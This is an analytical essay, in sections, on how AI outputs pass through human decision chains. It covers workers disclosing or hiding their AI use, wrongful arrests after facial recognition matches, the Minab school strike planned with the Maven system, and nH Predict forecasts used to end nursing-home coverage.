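People sometimes leave their AI use unmentioned without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, the most common practice was to disclose AI use only when a client asked. Some thought it unnecessary or awkward to bring up something so widespread, and only three (7%) said they would not disclose at all. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), one worker said that everyone put their work into AI because the employer told them to. Another 118 respondents (11.9%) expected colleagues to say that they had used AI and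 how much it had contributed. One wanted colleagues to explain what they had validated, which would help the next person more than just knowing that AI was involved.

Some workers instead overstate their use of AI. In a survey by the software company Visier, reported in TechRadar's *Employees are faking using AI at work to impress their bosses*, 48% of respondents admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise at least some of the time, and 45% felt pressured to use AI. In an office that rewards AI use, workers may therefore name a machine as the source of work that a person did.

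### What disclosure costs

People have good reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI, in tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a sense that using AI is less legitimate. Neither changing how the person framed the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss.

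Disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the writer as well as in the work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought its writer less qualified and less hard-working when the label was there. People with favourable views of AI reduced their trust less. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that readers in one study found news articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they judged them accurate and fair. Listing the articles' sources reduced this effect. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that disclosure in advertising sometimes raised trust and sometimes lowered it, and that the research it reviews comes only from American, Dutch and British samples.

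Getting caught seems to be worse. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that their findings suggest exposure erodes trust even more than disclosure does. This looks like an argument for honesty, but it depends on the chance of exposure. Let *c* be the trust a worker loses by disclosing, *e* the larger amount lost through exposure, and *p* the probability of exposure. A worker who cares only about reputation does better to stay silent when

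*p* < *c* / *e*.

If being exposed harms a worker twice as much as disclosing, the worker does better on average by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. Zindulka and colleagues cite studies in which people identified AI-generated text only 50% to 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so a worker who removes the obvious signs can reasonably expect not to be caught.

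### Declarations after the fact

Both forgetting and concealment therefore weaken a rule that asks people to declare their AI use afterwards. Zindulka's experiment allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. Its four combinations were about equally common, so entirely honest participants would have failed to declare about 41% of the AI's ideas, and about a quarter of the ideas they did declare would have been their own. If only four in five participants (an invented figure) were willing to declare anything, they would declare less than half of the AI's ideas.

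Harsher penalties for false declarations could discourage concealment, but they would also punish honest mistakes, and investigators could not tell the two apart by how confident someone seems. Broad questions should be easier to answer truthfully, because people probably remember whether they used AI on a report better than they remember which of its ideas came from AI. The experiment didn't test this. Some rules require details that people can't reconstruct. Zindulka and colleagues note that journals may require authors to disclose AI assistance in manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and that courts may ask about a document months after it was filed.

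In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says it is unrealistic to expect students to give details of their AI use from memory, and recommends documenting the process from the start. If the software kept this record automatically, students would rely less on memory and find it harder to conceal their AI use. The record would still miss some influence, such as an idea that someone reads in a chatbot's answer and later writes up in their own words.

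Even an honest declaration covers only what its author knows. The director of the bridge department could declare in good faith that no AI helped to prepare the budget, because neither the director nor the manager ever saw the program's screen. The analyst did see it, so the best time to ask about AI use is when the analyst types the 12-year figure into the file.

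## Facial recognition matches that became arrests

When police run a photograph through a facial recognition program, they often send the result to a detective at another agency, who may build a line-up around it and then present the result and the line-up to a judge. In August 2024, a process like this led to the arrest of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. Police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, accused him of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later, and in June 2026 he sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation.

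The arrest and the dropped charges are established. Most of what is known about how officers handled the match comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which quotes police notes and the warrant but gives only Dillon's side. It makes some claims "upon information and belief", meaning his lawyers think they are true but can't yet prove them.

### What a search returns

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person. The program converts the face into a numerical template, compares it with the templates of faces in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It returns a list of the most similar faces, sometimes hundreds. At most one person on the list is the culprit, and if the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

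The score measures how similar two face templates are, and different programs use different scales. A score of 93% therefore doesn't mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many other people look equally similar and on whether the culprit is in the database.

Suppose the database holds *N* faces. Let *f* be the chance that an innocent person's face scores at least 93% against this probe image, and *q* the chance that the culprit is in the database and scores that high. Over many such searches, the share of high-scoring candidates who really are the culprit is

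*q* / (*q* + *N* × *f*).

FACES, a Florida police database run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. For simplicity, we can treat each image as a different person and use an invented value of 0.5 for *q*. If one innocent face in ten million scores at least 93%, a search turns up almost four innocent lookalikes on average, and a candidate who scores that high has an 11.5% chance of being the culprit. If only one innocent face in a billion scores that high, the chance is about 93%. A detective who sees only the score can't tell which of these rates applies.

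A bad photograph raises the risk of a false match because the culprit's own face is less likely to score well against it. Dillon's lawyers believe the probe images were phone photos an officer had taken of the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

### From the sergeant's email to the judge

The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, had footage of the suspect but no name. He searched booking photographs and the county's sex-offender registry without success, then sent the suspect's picture to neighbouring agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran it through a facial recognition program and emailed O'Connell the result. O'Connell recorded "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon in his notes.

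Much of the important information seems to have been lost when Walters passed the result to O'Connell. The complaint alleges that Walters did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned, what they scored, that the image was poor, or that the result was only a lead. There is no indication that O'Connell asked. Similarly, the analyst in the bridge example entered "12 years" without the range or the warning.

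O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon says he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and that O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. O'Connell also had evidence that the suspect was someone else. Brenda Wilson, the restaurant's manager, had described the suspect as a regular customer, which is unlikely for a man who lived 300 miles away. In January 2024, licence plate readers showed no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. This evidence is weaker, because he could have come in another car or avoided the cameras.

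Wilson picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up two days before the licence plate results came back. The file then shows no activity for about six months. On July 31, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93% match and Wilson's choice of photograph. According to the complaint, it left out the phone call, the licence plate search, Wilson's remark about a regular customer and the distance to Dillon's home.

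The application did disclose that the photographs had gone through a facial recognition program. The match had therefore been labeled as coming from a machine at every step, but this didn't prevent the arrest. The label may even have contributed to the arrest, if "93% match" sounded like a laboratory result. The judge needed to know about the poor image, the other candidates and the evidence against the match, which a label that only names the machine doesn't provide.

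### How a line-up repeats the match

The line-up was supposed to be a human check on the program. Police normally put a suspect's photograph among "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent who look somewhat like the suspect. This test is reasonable when police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance, such as a fingerprint or a tip. But a facial recognition program picks a person because he looks like the culprit, and police then choose fillers who look like that person. Even if he is innocent, he will probably resemble the culprit more than any filler does.

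A witness's identification can be much weaker evidence when any innocent suspect is likely to be a lookalike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, raising the earlier 11.5% chance to about 44%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, and the chance goes from 11.5% to 13.5%. An officer unaware of this problem sees only that the witness picked the person the software matched.

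The ACLU slightly overstates its case when it says that Wilson's identification "merely repeats" the match, because a witness who knows the culprit well may reject a lookalike. Wilson said she had seen the suspect several times, so she was in some ways better placed to identify him than a stranger who had glimpsed him once. But more than two months had passed since the incident, and she had been busy that night and had not followed the suspect's exchange with the child. Wilson wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Police never showed the child any photographs.

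In more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests the ACLU counts, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up that police assembled after a facial recognition search. This share doesn't measure how often witnesses are fooled, because cases in which they rejected a lookalike rarely become public.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition program had falsely matched him to the thief, and a witness had then picked his photograph from a line-up. The witness worked for a security contractor and had only seen the thief on video. The program and the witness had both relied on the same surveillance footage, so neither could provide much of a check on the other.

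In other cases an officer makes the comparison. In Reno, Nevada, the Peppermill Casino's system matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. A police officer arrested Killinger although his driver's licence showed a different name, and suggested that an employee of the licensing agency might have conspired to give him a false one. A detective who later watched video of the banned man saw that he was not Killinger, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. She found no evidence of a conspiracy. The arresting officer's theory is an example of automation bias, because he explained away evidence that should have made him doubt the match.

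A former guard at the casino says in a sworn declaration that about half of the system's alerts were false, and that some false matches had similarity scores of 100%. The casino's security director put the figure at around 10%. The casino has settled with Killinger, whose lawyers have asked the court to find the city liable without a trial.

### Who answers for the match

Each agency in Dillon's case has put the responsibility on someone else. The deputy who arrested him told him the investigation was "all Jacksonville". The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision on the warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office, which reviews such requests. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, said he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for bringing him a facial recognition hit as probable cause, the reasonable ground for suspicion that American police need for an arrest.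 The Pinellas sheriff's office blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer for relying solely on the search.

This is the problem of many hands, although the complaint is fairly precise about what each person contributed. If the allegations are true, O'Connell seems more responsible than someone in a moral crumple zone, because he had contrary evidence and months to act on it. Walters had less control over the arrest but more over what O'Connell knew about the search. The complaint also criticizes O'Connell's employment record, which fits awkwardly with its argument that his conduct was a predictable result of poor training and weak policies. Both could be true, but choosing the wrong officer calls for a different remedy than a badly designed procedure does.

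The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax that it could not comment on pending litigation (*Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*). Dillon's lawyers amended the complaint on July 13, 2026, dropping the Pinellas sheriff and leaving the city, O'Connell, Walters and Waters as defendants. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

The ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, said that police had used FACES, but the amended version from July says only that the sheriff's office has access to FACES and other systems. More than two years after the search, Dillon's lawyers were apparently no longer prepared to name the program that had produced the 93%. A provenance record attached to Walters's email would have identified it.

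A similar dispute is under way in North Dakota. Fargo police sought a nationwide warrant for Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee, after West Fargo police passed them a match. She spent six months in jail. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city, in its answer to her lawsuit, stresses that other agencies ran the searches. The city admits that it had no formal written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, but denies that its detective relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification. If a court accepts that the city is less responsible because other agencies ran the searches, police departments will have less reason to learn how the searches work.

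### The "investigative lead only" warning

The usual safeguard is a rule that a match is only an investigative lead. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule in its written policy, which says officers must act on the agency's "own identity determination and not solely" on the search results. Florence, Kentucky, has a similar policy, according to a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom a Florence detective arrested for cheque fraud after a false match.

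The warning is correct, but it tells officers little about what to do next. An officer who arranges a line-up can honestly believe that the agency has made its own determination. Almost any second piece of evidence, even one that depends on the match, satisfies a rule against relying "solely" on a match. The Jacksonville Beach policy gave no guidance on image quality, line-ups or what to tell a judge.

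Detroit closed much of this loophole when it settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires officer training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Indiana also forbids arrests based only on a match and a line-up, according to the ACLU.

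Detroit's rule would probably have stopped Dillon's arrest, because the application contained no other evidence that he was the suspect. It would also have pushed O'Connell to look for better evidence. The suspect did not order at the counter, so the ACLU believes he ordered through a website or an app, which would have left a name, phone number or payment record. O'Connell allegedly never asked for those records, which could have cleared Dillon and perhaps identified the real suspect.

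According to the complaint, at least twenty jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, while Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A ban prevents this kind of wrongful arrest but also gives up the leads that turn out to be right. Detroit's rule keeps the leads and requires police to do the work that the warning assumes they will do.

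### What judges and defendants learn

In Osorio's case, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November 2026 that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss the suit and, at this stage, denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The judge saw good reason to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case continue. But it gives police a reason to tell judges more, because they could now lose their immunity if they leave things out.

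Sometimes the judge doesn't learn about the search at all. In *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*, the ACLU of Ohio argues that a detective concealed a facial recognition search by using the word "identification" in a warrant affidavit. A trial court excluded the resulting evidence, but in September 2025 an appeals court reversed that order and sent the case back. If the ACLU is right, the Ohio judge lacked the same caveats as Dillon's judge and, unlike Dillon's judge, also didn't know that a program had been used.

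Defendants need more detail than judges do, because they can't challenge a match without seeing how police obtained it. Prosecutors in New Jersey charged Francisco Arteaga with armed robbery after New York police ran a search for New Jersey investigators and returned his photograph as a possible match, and witnesses then picked him from line-ups. The defence asked for information about the program, its error rates, the original and edited probe images, the list of candidates and the analyst's training. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that he was entitled to disclosure because he needed it to test whether the search was reliable. Unlike Williams and Dillon, Arteaga is not known to be the wrong man.

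In 2015, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida used the facial recognition program FACES to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the seller in a $50 drug deal, although the program had rated the match as low-confidence. The analyst later testified that she did not understand how the algorithm worked, and detectives conceded that they had never received photographs of the other possible matches. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but according to the ACLU, he could not get enough information before trial to challenge it.

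Disclosure to the defence is limited because it comes after the arrest. Dillon had already spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for bail. Disclosure could still deter careless searches if analysts expect someone to eventually read the candidate list.

### The police case for the tool

Police value facial recognition because it can suggest a name when they have few other leads. O'Connell's ordinary searches had failed, and a man who approaches a child in a restaurant may do it again. Witnesses also make mistakes when no facial recognition is involved, so a ban would not end wrongful identifications. Even Dillon told Action News Jax that he did not deny the technology was "a tool in the toolbox", but said it could not replace police work.

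Supporters can also note that the 15 known wrongful arrests across the country are few compared with the number of searches. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the original complaint. But nobody can calculate how often the arrests are wrong without knowing how many searches lead to an arrest.

The Pinellas sheriff's office describes failures to investigate a match as "a people problem". Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports a case that partly supports this view. A sex offender had used photographs of a supermarket assistant manager on a dating app while trying to meet someone he believed was a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through the facial recognition program FACES and arrested the manager. A more accurate program would have made the same match,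 because the face was his, but police still needed to find out who controlled the account.

This is a good argument for using facial recognition to find people to investigate, but it doesn't support arresting them before anyone has investigated.

### How many wrongful arrests

As of June 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 people in the United States whom police were known to have wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. The true number is almost certainly higher. The complaint's list of cases does not include Osorio's or Killinger's, although Killinger's may not fit the definition because a casino ran the search. The supermarket manager's arrest came to light about three months after Dillon sued.

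Many cases take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, arrested in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Others may never become public, because a person whose charges are dropped may not learn that a program suggested their name, and an innocent person who pleads guilty is not counted among wrongful arrests. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how the official account can omit the AI step once police have found other evidence against a suspect. A reliable count would require police to record every search and what happened to each person it named, including those who never went to court.

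## The strike on a school in Minab and AI-assisted targeting

On February 28, 2026, the day the United States and Israel launched a war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once belonged to the base. American intelligence records still listed the site as military. That listing passed through a database, a planning system and several groups of people before commanders approved the strike.

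Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty International puts the number at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

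The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of what is known about the chain of decisions behind the strike comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is a Bloomberg News investigation from September 2026, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Most later articles repeat it. CNN published a partly different account in July, though it may share some sources with Bloomberg. The officials may also prefer the blame to fall on another office.

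### How a school stayed on the target list

Public information could have identified the building as a school. Satellite images show it inside the military compound in 2013, and with a fence and a separate entrance by 2016. Bloomberg reports that a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found the school also had a website and was active on social media.

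The main military intelligence database still kept the old classification. Hürriyet Daily News cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings, who said that US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, relied on coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Bloomberg reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks in a system that was not connected to the main database. The exact wording of those remarks is not public. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) describes them as a warning that the school should be removed from the target list, which goes further than Bloomberg's account. Kaine also writes that the military kept revalidating the site as a legitimate target. If so, somebody confirmed the old classification, perhaps more than once, without seeing the remarks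 or without acting on them.

According to a June New York Times report, cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the painted walls and the pitch, which were visible a year earlier. The officials' imagery may have been older or less detailed than the report suggests, or the school may have been in the picture without anyone recognising it. Newer images would fix the problem if the old ones did not show the school, but not if nobody recognised it.

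In the CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, then approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

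Analysts had been updating the records but did not finish in time. They started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing the target, because a missile launcher can move overnight. It makes less sense for protecting civilians, because a building's coordinates can stay correct for decades even if its occupants change from sailors to schoolchildren.

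### What Maven did

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir, to plan and coordinate operations. It combines more than 150 data inputs, such as satellite images and drone feeds, into one picture for commanders. Military Times reports that it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike plans.

According to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets". Preparing such lists, including assessing how each target served the operation's aims, had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but much of this work took several minutes with Maven.

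Bloomberg's wording leaves open whether the software or the staff recommended the site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the more definite claim that Maven recommended it. No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise concludes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it.

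The role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that works with Maven, is also unclear. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither account describes what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab record.

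Even if software did rank the site highly, the ranking would explain little about the original mistake. A Revolutionary Guard naval facility was an obvious priority on the first day of a war with Iran, so a program that relied on the site's classification as one could put a school near the top of the list even if its ranking method was sound.

### The people who approved it

The human reviews came after Maven. Target approval has traditionally involved imagery specialists, lawyers and operational commanders, among others. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that humans retain the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab, but this was his opinion, not a first-hand account. The names of the people who approved the target and the information they had in front of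 them are not public.

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might have asked about the school, but officials told Bloomberg that no member of these teams reviewed the site before the strike. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. The officials said it did not happen partly because of cuts to the teams and partly because leaders chose not to involve them in planning. Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one.

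The officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the site. The review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, and anyone who searched for the school's name would have found its website. But a reviewer who worked only from the main database would have repeated its mistake.

### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was more likely a common human mistake in wartime. Former military officials told Semafor much the same, pointing to outdated data that people had curated. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school.

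By September, officials involved in the investigation were attributing a larger role in the strike to AI. They told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, and that some had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from the contract.

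These statements could all be true. A human error could have left the wrong classification in the database, Maven could have worked as specified, and staff could still have relied on it for a check that it did not perform. This would be an omission error and an unusually clear case of over-trust, because Maven, according to Palantir, was never meant to perform that check.

Palantir's defence has limits. Contracts settle what a company owes its customer, but a planning tool that displays a ten-year-old classification the same way as a new one is likely to cause misunderstandings. Whether Maven displayed the age of the Minab record is not public. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, some of them at Centcom's headquarters, where they keep the software running. They may have been well placed to notice users' misunderstandings, but there is no public evidence that they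 did.

Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven the ability to recheck intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said it had already caught some anomalies. The check was therefore technically possible, though this does not prove that Palantir should have built it earlier. It may save lives, but it will also give staff a better reason to assume that Maven has caught any outdated intelligence, so the errors it misses could become harder for people to find.

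The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile. If the databases already carried warnings about old records, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to flag them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or perhaps commanders saw them and the staff who prepared the lists did not. Responsibility depends heavily on who saw the warnings, because a commander who read one and went ahead chose to do so, while a planner who saw an entry without one was misinformed.

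There is little evidence on Maven's wider record. In *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation of early military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians and reported that harm increased when the military introduced it. The software may not have caused the increase, since the pace or type of strikes may also have changed.

### Why the age of the data mattered more than the AI label

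People in this chain needed to know when someone had last verified the site and that an analyst had since seen it change. Telling them that they were looking at machine output would have made little difference, because they knew they were using Maven and, as far as anyone has reported, the site's classification was an old human judgement.

According to CNN, commanders did get a general warning about old data, but such a warning is easy to dismiss when it applies to a large share of the records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list has 1,000 targets, of which ten have become civilian sites. The database marks 600 records as out of date, including all ten. A marked target then has a 1.7% chance of being civilian, compared with 1% for the list as a whole, so a commander in a hurry will be tempted to ignore the warning.

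Now suppose analysts have left notes about new walls or entrances on 20 records, including eight of the ten civilian sites. A target with such a note has a 40% chance of being civilian, and removing all 20 from the first day's list would hardly affect the operation. The 2019 remarks on Minab seem to have been such a note, but they were stored in a system that did not supply information to the target list.

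The commanders are still responsible, because anyone who approved all 600 marked targets should have expected to hit about ten civilian sites. If rechecking a record took an hour, 25 analysts working eight hours a day could have rechecked all 600 in three days.

### The duty to verify a target

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must check what they are attacking. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds all states.

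A school, even one in a building that used to be part of a military base, is a civilian object unless an armed force is using it for military purposes. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The law therefore allows for honest mistakes by people who checked what they reasonably could.

In the commanders' defence, planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a slower start might have cost American lives. Commanders also can't personally inspect a thousand sites, so they have to rely on their staff and databases. But the United States chose when to start the war, which makes a lack of time a weaker excuse than it would be for a unit under fire. The building was a fixed target, so planners could have left it for a later day while someone checked it. And if CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew the records they relied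 on were out of date.

The duty falls on people, and more than one person can have it at once. It would cover both the planners who put the site on the list and the commanders who approved it. Palantir's contract can't transfer the duty to the company, and a commander can't fulfill it by assuming that the software has done the checking. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 presumably neither planned the attack nor decided on it. If the launch crew received only coordinates, it would be an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone.

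Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026), published less than two weeks after the strike, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The stronger evidence of such a failure is how easily someone could have discovered that the intelligence was wrong. Its age alone doesn't prove the failure, because a ten-year-old record of a naval base is often still correct.

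In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This finding also covered a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. To convict an individual, a court would have to establish what that person knew, and the public record is weakest on this point.

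### The unpublished investigation

A general from outside Centcom led the Pentagon's investigation and submitted the findings to Centcom in April, according to Cohen. His sources said Centcom had restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, although officers still launching strikes on Iran could have learned from them. They also said nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official disputed the implied criticism and said the investigation was meant to replace that review. The official explained the delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved many layers.

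In September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials intended to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest. It appears not to have been published by mid-November.

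Congress is the natural forum, in Bovens's sense, for holding the military to account for the strike, but it has received few answers so far. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing.

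## Predicted recovery times and refused nursing care

Some of the military staff working on the Minab strike reportedly trusted Maven to make a check it didn't perform, but there is no sign that anyone told them to. At naviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers, managers set staff a numerical target for staying close to the forecasts of a computer program called nH Predict. It estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home after leaving hospital.

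naviHealth works for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Much of what the public knows about nH Predict comes from Ross and Herman (2023), in *Finalist*, a collection of their investigations for the health news outlet STAT. They relied on internal documents, patients' records and former employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

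### What the forecast measures

A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program finds similar patients in a database of about 6 million and produces a report with an expected length of stay and a discharge date. Several former employees found these reports helpful. A family that knows roughly when a patient will come home can arrange for a carer or a wheelchair ramp.

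The database records how long earlier patients stayed, which isn't always how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Their short stays shorten the forecasts for later patients.

An average recovery time is also a poor deadline for ending payment. Suppose five similar patients need 8, 10, 14, 20 and 33 days of care. The average is 17 days, which is good enough for deciding when to order a ramp. But if the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, two of the patients lose 3 and 16 days of care they need. How often this happens with nH Predict is unclear, because as of 2023 naviHealth had published no study of the program's accuracy.

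### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, entered a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she could leave after 16.6 days. naviHealth's reviewers repeatedly cited the estimate when assessing whether she still qualified for care. Two days before the denial, one of the company's medical directors cited it again in finding that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

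She lived alone, and according to notes from that month, her pain was at the top of the scale and she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

The number reached the medical director unchanged, and everyone who handled it apparently knew that a program had produced it. But the director used an estimate of when a patient like Walter would recover as evidence that Walter herself had recovered. A forecast made near the start of a stay can't show that, and the notes suggested that she hadn't. If the director followed the forecast over the notes, this was a commission error. The director may have had other reasons, but they did not persuade the federal judge who heard Walter's appeal.

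More than a year later, the judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the company owed Walter for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

Walter's case happened before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth and before the staff targets existed, so neither can explain it. The targets gave staff another reason to defer to the forecast.

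### A target for agreeing with the program

In 2022, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict had projected. For 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to the combined total for all of a case manager's patients, so if the program projected 100 days in total for ten patients, together they could stay 101.

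One case manager had 27 patients. If the program projected 17 days for each, the projected stays would total 459 days, and the case manager could exceed that by about 14 days under the 3% target or by less than five under the 1% target. An association of nursing homes described a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the 13.2 days the program projected. One such patient would use up either allowance unless others left early.

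The change from 3% to 1% may exaggerate how much stricter the target became. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home, while the 2022 document didn't mention them. Including them could make the target easier to meet, and a patient rushed back to hospital could improve the case manager's figures.

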